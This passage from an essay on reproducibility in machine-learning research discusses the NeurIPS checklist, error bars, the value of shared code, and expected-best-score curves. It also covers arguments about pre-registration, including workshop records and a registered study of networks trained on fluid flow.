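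Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful for judging a paper. Pineau and colleagues report no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers. The rise in shared code is encouraging, but the policy may not have caused it, because other conferences were promoting code sharing at the same time and NeurIPS had no comparison group without the policy.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), a later evaluation of a similar checklist at language-processing conferences, found that authors who planned to release their code after acceptance answered differently, with some choosing "yes", some "no" and some "not applicable". To estimate the checklist's effect, the researchers also had to compare authors' own answers with earlier figures that other researchers had checked by hand, so generous answers alone could make reporting appear to improve.

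### Two answers about error bars

Cai and colleagues, who trained language models to carry out machine-learning research, answered "no" to the checklist question on statistical significance because repeating the full training was "not feasible under our compute budget". But an appendix reports results from three training seeds. The paper mentions results prepared for a reply to reviewers, so the team probably added these runs during review and forgot to update the checklist.

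The extra runs lowered the measured gains considerably. On a collection of 13 research tasks, the main version of the 8-billion-weight model scored 9.1% higher than the original model, but the gain averaged over three training seeds was 4.4%. For the 14-billion-weight model, the gain fell from 5.9% to 4.0%. The abstract still reports an improvement of "up to 9%".

Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, compared ways of making a model ignore irrelevant parts of a text. They also answered "no" because they had no error bars or significance tests, but they reported both the average and the best of three seeds for one set of tasks. On a memory task with sequences 32 times longer than those in training, two of their variants scored as follows.

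| Variant | Average of three seeds | Best seed |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized ReLU | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Triweight (4/3-entmax) | 0.61 | 0.76 |

Normalized ReLU wins on its best seed but loses on the average of its three seeds. The three scores must add up to about 0.99, so the other two seeds scored almost zero. Readers can work this out only because Santos and colleagues reported both the best score and the average.

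A paper can also answer "yes" when there are exceptions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), a report on NeurIPS's own reviewing, answers "yes" on error bars but notes that one figure has none because there was no straightforward way to calculate them. Readers therefore learn more from the justification and the results than from the answer alone.

### Does shared code make results reproducible?

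In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) selected 30 highly cited experimental papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight because they could not get the required data or hardware. They spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22, using the original code if it was public and writing their own if it was not. They did not ask the original authors for help.

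| What the authors had shared | Papers attempted | Fully or partly reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| Data only | 15 | 5 (33%) |

These numbers are so small that, if sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 6% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables. The count of full successes is also generous. The six reported in the abstract match the number of papers for which every experiment Gundersen and colleagues completed agreed with the original, but for one of those papers they completed only one experiment out of ten.

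The two-thirds of data-only papers that Gundersen and colleagues failed to reproduce were not necessarily wrong. Of these ten papers, five produced no result at all, and the team ran out of time on seven. They cite an earlier study in which Raff independently rewrote the algorithms from 255 papers and reproduced 63.5% of the papers, so the time limit probably matters a lot.

Shared code still very plausibly helps, because it specifies details that a paper leaves out. The AI agents in the RECLAIM experiment also succeeded more often when authors had released more material. Gundersen and colleagues found that even poorly documented code was useful, but poorly documented data often led to failure.

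### Why a successful rerun can still be luck

Suppose the first invented team, which published the best of its 20 configurations, releases its code, data and random seed. Anyone who runs the code on similar equipment will get 80.6% again whether the added noise helps the network or does nothing, so the match is no evidence that the noise helps. If the noise does nothing and all the configurations are equally good, a run with a new seed will score 80.0% on average.

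To find out whether a gain was luck, someone has to change part of the experiment.

| What changes | What the new run can reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Mistakes in the reported numbers, or missing instructions |
| The random seed | A lucky training run |
| The test examples | A configuration that happened to suit the old test set |
| The baseline's tuning budget | A gain that came from unequal tuning |

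Shared code makes all four checks cheaper, but a rerun covers only the first. The retests of recommender systems also covered the last.

### Reporting the best score at every budget

The scores a team gets while tuning its method contain much of the information readers need, but they are normally thrown away. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) propose using them to estimate the best validation score someone could expect after trying one configuration, two, three and so on. The estimate requires no extra training.

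Sort the N validation scores from lowest to highest and call them v₁ to v_N. The expected best score after n trials is

Σ vᵢ × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all N scores. The part in square brackets is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn at random.

Suppose five configurations of a new method score 70, 75, 78, 79 and 80. If someone draws two of these scores, each from the full set of five, the probability that neither is 80 is (4/5)², or 16/25. The best is therefore 80 with probability 9/25. The probabilities for the other scores, from 70 up to 79, are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25 and 7/25. The expected best is

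(1 × 70 + 3 × 75 + 5 × 78 + 7 × 79 + 9 × 80) / 25 = 78.3

The table compares this method with an old one whose five configurations scored 76, 77, 77, 78 and 78.

| Configurations tried | New method | Old method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.4 | 77.2 |
| 2 | 78.3 | 77.6 |
| 3 | 79.0 | 77.8 |
| 5 | 79.6 | 77.9 |

A typical paper would report 80 against 78. The table shows that the old method is better for someone who can try only one configuration.

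Dodge and colleagues found a similar reversal in a real comparison. To rate the sentiment of film reviews, they tried 50 random configurations each of logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and a neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected score when up to about ten configurations were tried, and the neural network did when more were tried. They also checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a language-processing conference, and none reported everything Dodge and colleagues recommend.

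Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula allows the same score to be drawn twice, so its estimates are too low on average. They instead take every possible set of n different scores and average the highest score in each set. The new method's five scores form ten pairs, and the expected best of two rises from 78.3 to 78.8. In one simulation based on real results, the bias reversed the ranking of two networks. They also found that, when n was 20, a common way of calculating 95% confidence intervals for these estimates captured the true value only about 70% of the time.

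Both versions assume that the researchers chose their configurations at random. The formula does not apply when researchers tune by hand, using each score to decide what to try next, as almost half of the respondents to Bouthillier and Varoquaux's survey did. It also does not cover ideas that the team abandoned.

The selection effect also remains, so researchers should report the whole curve for the baseline too and compare the two methods at the same n.

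### The case against more statistics

Drummond argued in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* (2006) that the field already placed too much weight on statistical tests. A test assumes that the data are a random sample, but researchers collect benchmark datasets because they are available or convenient. One benchmark of DNA sequences had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, while the ratio in real DNA is closer to 1 to 20. A significant result on such data may not carry over to real problems.

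Drummond also objected that significance tests do not measure the size of an improvement. With enough data, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. The tests also cannot detect an unfair comparison, and Drummond noted that researchers often tuned their own algorithm carefully but left the baseline at its default settings.

Drummond worried more broadly that strict standards narrow research. Reviewers who demand a significance test may accept a small but statistically significant improvement and reject a new idea that nobody has fully evaluated. Researchers also neglect qualities that are hard to measure, such as whether a person can understand how a program reaches its decisions. Drummond, who returned to the subject in 2008, wanted researchers to choose and justify their own form of evaluation, and preferred confidence intervals to significance tests.

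Drummond is right that a significance test cannot correct a biased experiment, and Herrmann and colleagues later made the same point. Researchers can answer the objection about tiny differences by requiring a minimum improvement as well as significance, as Bouthillier and colleagues do with their 75% win rate. Drummond also accepted that tests might stop people from reading too much into large effects in small samples. That is a serious problem in this field, where researchers have drawn conclusions from five training runs or 62 scans.

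The fear of an orthodoxy looks less justified now. Later surveys of conference papers found few formal tests, and NeurIPS lets authors answer "no" on error bars if they justify it, which is close to what Drummond asked for. In 2026 it also lets authors label a paper as a negative result or as a risky idea with preliminary evidence, though it tells them to expect a high bar for both.

Benjamin Recht, who had led the work on new ImageNet test sets, raised a more basic question about the checklist in *Standard error of what now* (2025), asking what population the error bars are supposed to describe. An error bar estimates how much a result would vary if someone drew another sample, so it means little unless readers know what the sample was drawn from. *Error bars*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, gives a common example of the confusion: the standard error on a test set applies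 to one trained model, not to the method that produced it.

It is clear what variation some kinds of error bar measure. Researchers can draw random seeds from a known set of numbers, so error bars over seeds describe how much the score would vary if they trained again on the same data. Error bars over random splits of a dataset are similar. Under the NeurIPS checklist, authors should state which sources of variation they included.

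Recht's objection is much harder to answer when authors claim that a method works better in general, because usually nobody has defined the population of datasets, as Herrmann and colleagues pointed out. Error bars calculated from six convenient datasets cannot make up for the missing definition.

Recht also complains that researchers "fill out our checklists and format our error bars" at a conference that does not require code, and blames the influence of private companies. The 2019 figures only partly fit this explanation, because most papers with industry authors came with code by the final deadline, according to those authors. The organisers also had to consider confidential medical and financial data. But Recht has good reason to care more about code than error bars, because anyone with the code and enough computing time can check for a poorly tuned baseline, which error bars cannot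 reveal.

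## Registering the hypothesis before the experiment

Researchers who pre-register a study put their plan on record before they start, which shows what they expected beforehand. Shared code and checklists don't show this, because authors share the code and complete the checklist after seeing their results. In a stricter version of pre-registration, called a registered report, reviewers also judge the plan. If they accept it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan.

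Pre-registration is common in medicine and psychology but rare in AI. *Preregistering NLP research* (2021) reports that a search of the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-processing papers, found only four that mentioned pre-registration. For a magazine column, Gundersen checked the 20 top-ranked AI journals and found that none accepted registered reports.

### The workshops of 2019 to 2021

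Four researchers tried preregistration in 2019 at ICCV, a leading computer-vision conference. In *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?*, Henriques, Albanie and colleagues (2019) required prospective authors to propose a hypothesis and a planned experiment, without any results. Reviewers judged whether the experiment could prove or disprove the hypothesis. Authors then had 11 weeks to run the experiment. The organisers welcomed negative results because good ideas that fail usually go unpublished, so other groups waste time trying them again.

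Three of the four helped run a larger trial at NeurIPS 2020. In *The pre-registration experiment*, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) argued that reviewers relied too heavily on whether a paper beat the best published score. Without scores, authors would have to persuade reviewers with theory, earlier evidence and a sound experimental design.

The records of these workshops are incomplete. For 2019, CVF's *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019) contains five papers, and VisionBib's index *Journals starting with prer* lists two more. For 2020, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020) contains 23 completed papers. Seven of the eight proposals presented as talks that year are among the 23, so the organisers must have accepted at least 24. The completion rate for all proposals may have been lower than seven in eight, since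 the organisers probably chose the stronger ones for talks.

It is unclear how often the hypotheses turned out to be right. The organisers summarised the positive and negative results in a talk the following year, but its abstract (NeurIPS, *Opening remarks*, 2021) gives no figures. *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning* (Forde and Paganini, 2019) cites a study of 127 registered reports in biomedicine and psychology, 61% of which published negative results. In Cohen's survey of ordinary AI papers, the share was 4 in 150. The fields and definitions differ, but such a large gap suggests that ordinary publishing hides many failures.

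In *The pre-registration workshop*, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues called the 2020 pilot successful and cited requests from the community as the reason for repeating it at NeurIPS 2021. However, the 2021 workshop's website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists only ten accepted proposals, fewer than half as many as in 2020. Later papers on pre-registration mention no further NeurIPS workshops, so the series probably ended in 2021.

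The likely reasons are practical. Gundersen points out that most AI conferences have a single deadline and one round of review, while a registered report needs two. If authors don't finish in time, the conference is left with a plan and no results. In 2021, authors submitted proposals by 19 September and had until the following 7 May to submit the completed papers. The finished papers appeared in a workshop volume rather than the main conference's proceedings, which many researchers would consider a poor reward for the extra work.

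### A registered study of fluid flow

Researchers can also register a plan without outside reviewers. Modgil (2026) did this in *Readable Is Not Steerable* for three studies of whether neural networks that process images of a moving fluid learn physical quantities. Each network condenses an image into a list of numbers, its internal code. A quantity is readable if a simple formula can recover it from the code, and prominent if it dominates the code's main patterns. It is steerable if adjusting the code changes that quantity in the image the network produces.

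Before each test, Modgil saved the hypotheses, decision rules and analysis program in a dated record. The program then opened the test data once. In the second and third studies, the software opened the data only if the registered plan was in place and unchanged. Modgil also recorded a digital fingerprint of each trained network beforehand, so that nobody could later swap in a better one.

Every result in the paper has one of three tags. "Confirmatory" means Modgil fixed the rule in advance and applied it once to the sealed data. "Exploratory" means the result comes from other data, which Modgil could use freely while adapting the experiments. "Post hoc" means Modgil chose the analysis after seeing the results.

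| Study | Registered prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A network trained to predict the flow organises its code around physical quantities better than an untrained one | Failed all three criteria | Not supported |
| 2 | Training networks to draw the flow makes its amount of swirl prominent, and a common extra training rule lowers that prominence by at least 0.20 in two types of network | The first part held; the reductions were 0.34 and 0.15 | Partially supported |
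| 3 | A new design gives separate "dials" for the flow's strength and its pattern in at least four of five networks | Three of five | Partially supported |

Several of these conclusions would have looked better without the rules and tags. In the first study, the trained network had to beat the untrained one by a set margin on at least three of five quantities, including the share of the fluid dominated by rotation. It did so on three, but not on that one. If Modgil had dropped the rotation condition afterwards, the verdict would have risen to "partially supported". But a network trained on made-up physics and another that never saw motion would also have passed the weakened test, so passing it would have been little evidence that the network had learned real physics.

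The first study also found an appealing result by accident. In a network trained to predict future images, the swirl had a prominence score of 0.82, compared with 0.51 in an untrained network. Modgil labelled the result post hoc, rather than claiming that predicting the future teaches a network physics, and explored further. Networks that only redrew the present image did just as well. This led to the second study's hypothesis about drawing, which held in new networks on sealed data, with scores of 0.86 and 0.80, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network.

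The other half of that study shows why testing new networks mattered. In the type of network that failed, the extra training rule lowered prominence by only 0.15 in networks trained from fresh seeds. In the networks from the exploratory stage, it lowered prominence by 0.26 on the same sealed data, which would have passed. The smaller effect was still clearly above zero, so without a registered minimum Modgil could have reported success for both types.

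In the third study, Modgil used two methods to find the pattern dial. Each worked in three of the five networks, but not the same three. Counting a success by either method would have given five out of five, with none in the six control networks. Modgil reports this combined result but excludes it from the verdict because it gives each network two chances to succeed.

Even the claim in the paper's title comes from an exploratory result. Modgil found a direction in the code from which the flow's pattern could be read with a correlation of at least 0.97, but moving the code in that direction barely changed the image. The contrast is too large to be explained by a lucky random seed, though it comes from one family of small networks.

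These experiments were too small to give precise results, even though they were registered. With three successes in five, the true success rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. A design that works 90% of the time would still miss the target of four in five about 8% of the time. The three exploratory runs all succeeded, but that would happen about 22% of the time (0.6³) even with a design that works only 60% of the time.

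### What physicists specify in advance

Before the NeurIPS trials, Forde and Paganini had called for a workshop with registered reports, and Paganini helped to organise the 2020 trial. They took particle physics as their model. Physicists calculate what they should observe under the accepted theory and under a new one. They also estimate their uncertainties, so they know before collecting any data whether the experiment could detect the difference.

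Forde and Paganini apply this to a new activation function:

observed performance = baseline performance + μ × predicted improvement

If μ is 1, the function helps as much as the researchers predicted, and if μ is 0, it doesn't help at all. The result also depends on choices that the experiment isn't meant to test, such as the dataset and the learning rate. Physicists call these nuisance parameters. Researchers should measure their effects separately and include them in the uncertainty of μ.

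Suppose the researchers predict an improvement of one point and measure 0.8, with a standard error of 0.3 from variation between seeds. The 95% interval for μ runs from 0.2 to 1.4, which excludes zero. If the choice of settings and datasets adds a further standard error of 0.8, the total is √(0.3² + 0.8²), or about 0.85. The interval then runs from −0.9 to 2.5, so the experiment cannot distinguish the predicted improvement from none. Forde and Paganini suspect that many papers claiming record scores have this problem.

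Unlike physicists, machine-learning researchers can rarely derive numerical predictions from an established theory. But they can estimate the size of an effect from exploratory runs and register that estimate, as the second invented team did with its half-point gain. Forde and Paganini advise starting with rough measurements of main effects, such as how much batch normalization speeds up training, before studying how it interacts with a network's depth.

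### A form in two parts

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, designed a pre-registration form for research that predicts outcomes from data. They worry that researchers can choose an easy version of the question after seeing which version gives a good score. In one project on social media, a model was almost 100% accurate at predicting whether a post would get at least ten re-posts, because few posts do. A model that predicted the number of re-posts from the same data explained only about 35% of the variation.

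Researchers complete the first part of the form before training any model. They state what they will predict and from which information, how they will divide and clean the data, how they will measure success, and which baselines they will use. They can then try as many models as they like on the training and validation data. Before opening the test data, they complete the second part, which records the final model, its settings and random seed, and any changes to the original plan.

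Hofman and colleagues tried the form with six doctoral students, who had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers and discuss the experience. Several students needed reminders to commit to one plan. One later thought of a better way to fill in missing answers but kept to the registered one. Five of the six saw benefits in the form. Yet when the researchers asked the students what they would do if their model's score on the test data was disappointing, three described changing the model and using the test data again. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the form made the students' results more reliable.

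### Recording the pilot trials

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for studies in which language models replace human participants, for example in economic games. Researchers would register the exact version of each model, the full prompts, the sampling settings, and how they will treat refusals. They would also disclose their pilot trials, including how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis.

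Vaccaro used anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it, to demonstrate the problem. The experiment combined nine models, three background prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for extreme answers, giving 2,430 versions. People usually score between 0.3 and 0.6 on the scale used. Results ranged from below zero, meaning that the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and present them as a robust finding.

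Some of that range may reflect real differences between models and questions, and some may be noise. In either case, a result from a single version is weak evidence about language models in general. If someone tries 15 prompts and registers the one that produced anchoring, new answers to that prompt can rule out a lucky sample, but the effect may still be absent with the other 14. Readers can use the pilot history to judge how narrow the claim should be. Researchers can also register all 15 prompts and a rule for combining the results.

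### Running the experiment first

Researchers can run an experiment, see that it worked, and then register it. Vaccaro's template asks them to confirm that they have not begun collecting data, and argues that a public record makes lying riskier. But a dishonest researcher could still lie about this and about pilot trials.

Running an experiment before registering its hypothesis does little harm if the registered test uses new seeds and new data, because a lucky gain would then tend to disappear. The harm comes when researchers present the earlier run as the registered test.

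Modgil's software lock protects against accidentally opening the test data too early. It could not stop someone determined to cheat, because the simulator that produced the data can generate any number of similar flows. The safeguard is stronger if someone else holds the test data or chooses the seeds, as Kaggle and Prime Intellect do in their contests.

Registration cannot correct a bad plan. A team can register a comparison with an untuned baseline, follow the plan exactly, and confirm an improvement that comes entirely from tuning only its own method. The best argument for registered reports is that reviewers could object to such a plan before the team had used any computing time.

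### Speed, and work that should stay exploratory

Gundersen accepts that registered reports may be unsuitable when researchers need to publish a new idea before someone else does. In the workshops, authors waited three weeks for decisions in 2019 and almost five in 2021. An AI agent that tries 700 changes in two days cannot wait that long for a decision on each one.

Plain pre-registration avoids the delay, because it only needs someone to date the document. Modgil completed all three studies, including the exploration between them, in about two weeks. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, object instead that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be." Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because researchers can easily run hundreds and report one. The selection effect supports Vaccaro's argument, provided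 that researchers register the final retest and not every trial.

But if researchers skip review, no journal has promised to publish a negative result. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that many pre-registered studies may never be published. In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue that predictive performance alone is a poor measure of a paper's worth, and that rewarding it wastes effort and gives researchers the wrong incentives. They want publishing negative results to become normal. Registration would make such results more informative, because readers could see that the researchers had planned a fair test and had not simply given up early.

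Critics of registration are right that most useful work is exploratory, but this only limits what people should register. One of Hofman and colleagues' students worried that the form would have prevented an earlier discovery about transformers, then realised that the work was exploratory and didn't need the form. Vaccaro and Gundersen also exempt exploration. Modgil's best-supported finding is that training a network to draw the flow makes its swirl prominent. This began as an unplanned result and became convincing only after a registered test.

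### Which claims repay registration

Registration helps most when researchers have many reasonable choices and a strong reason to prefer one answer. Hofman and colleagues expect it to be especially useful where new data are hard to get, because researchers are tempted to reuse the test set. They see less need for it when a company receives new data every day, since overfitting will eventually show up. An established benchmark also leaves researchers fewer choices, because it fixes the data and the scoring rule.

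| Claim | Value of registration | What to register |
|---|---|---|
| A new method is better in general | High | Datasets, tuning budgets and the smallest gain that counts |
| A method works for a particular reason | High | A result that other explanations do not predict |
| Language models share a human bias | High | Models, prompts and the rule for combining results |
| One trained network beats another on a fixed benchmark | Low | Little beyond the final choice of network |
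| A new method looks promising, or a network does something unexpected | None yet | The follow-up test |
| A theorem is true | None | Nothing, because readers or a computer can check the proof |

Registration also adds little for very large effects, such as the switch to reasoning in Greek in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's models. It is more useful for a claimed improvement of half a point, particularly if other teams will spend months of computing time building on it. A registered test can require little extra computing by comparison. Modgil's third registered test, including training new networks, took about nine of the project's 70 hours of computing on a single consumer graphics card.
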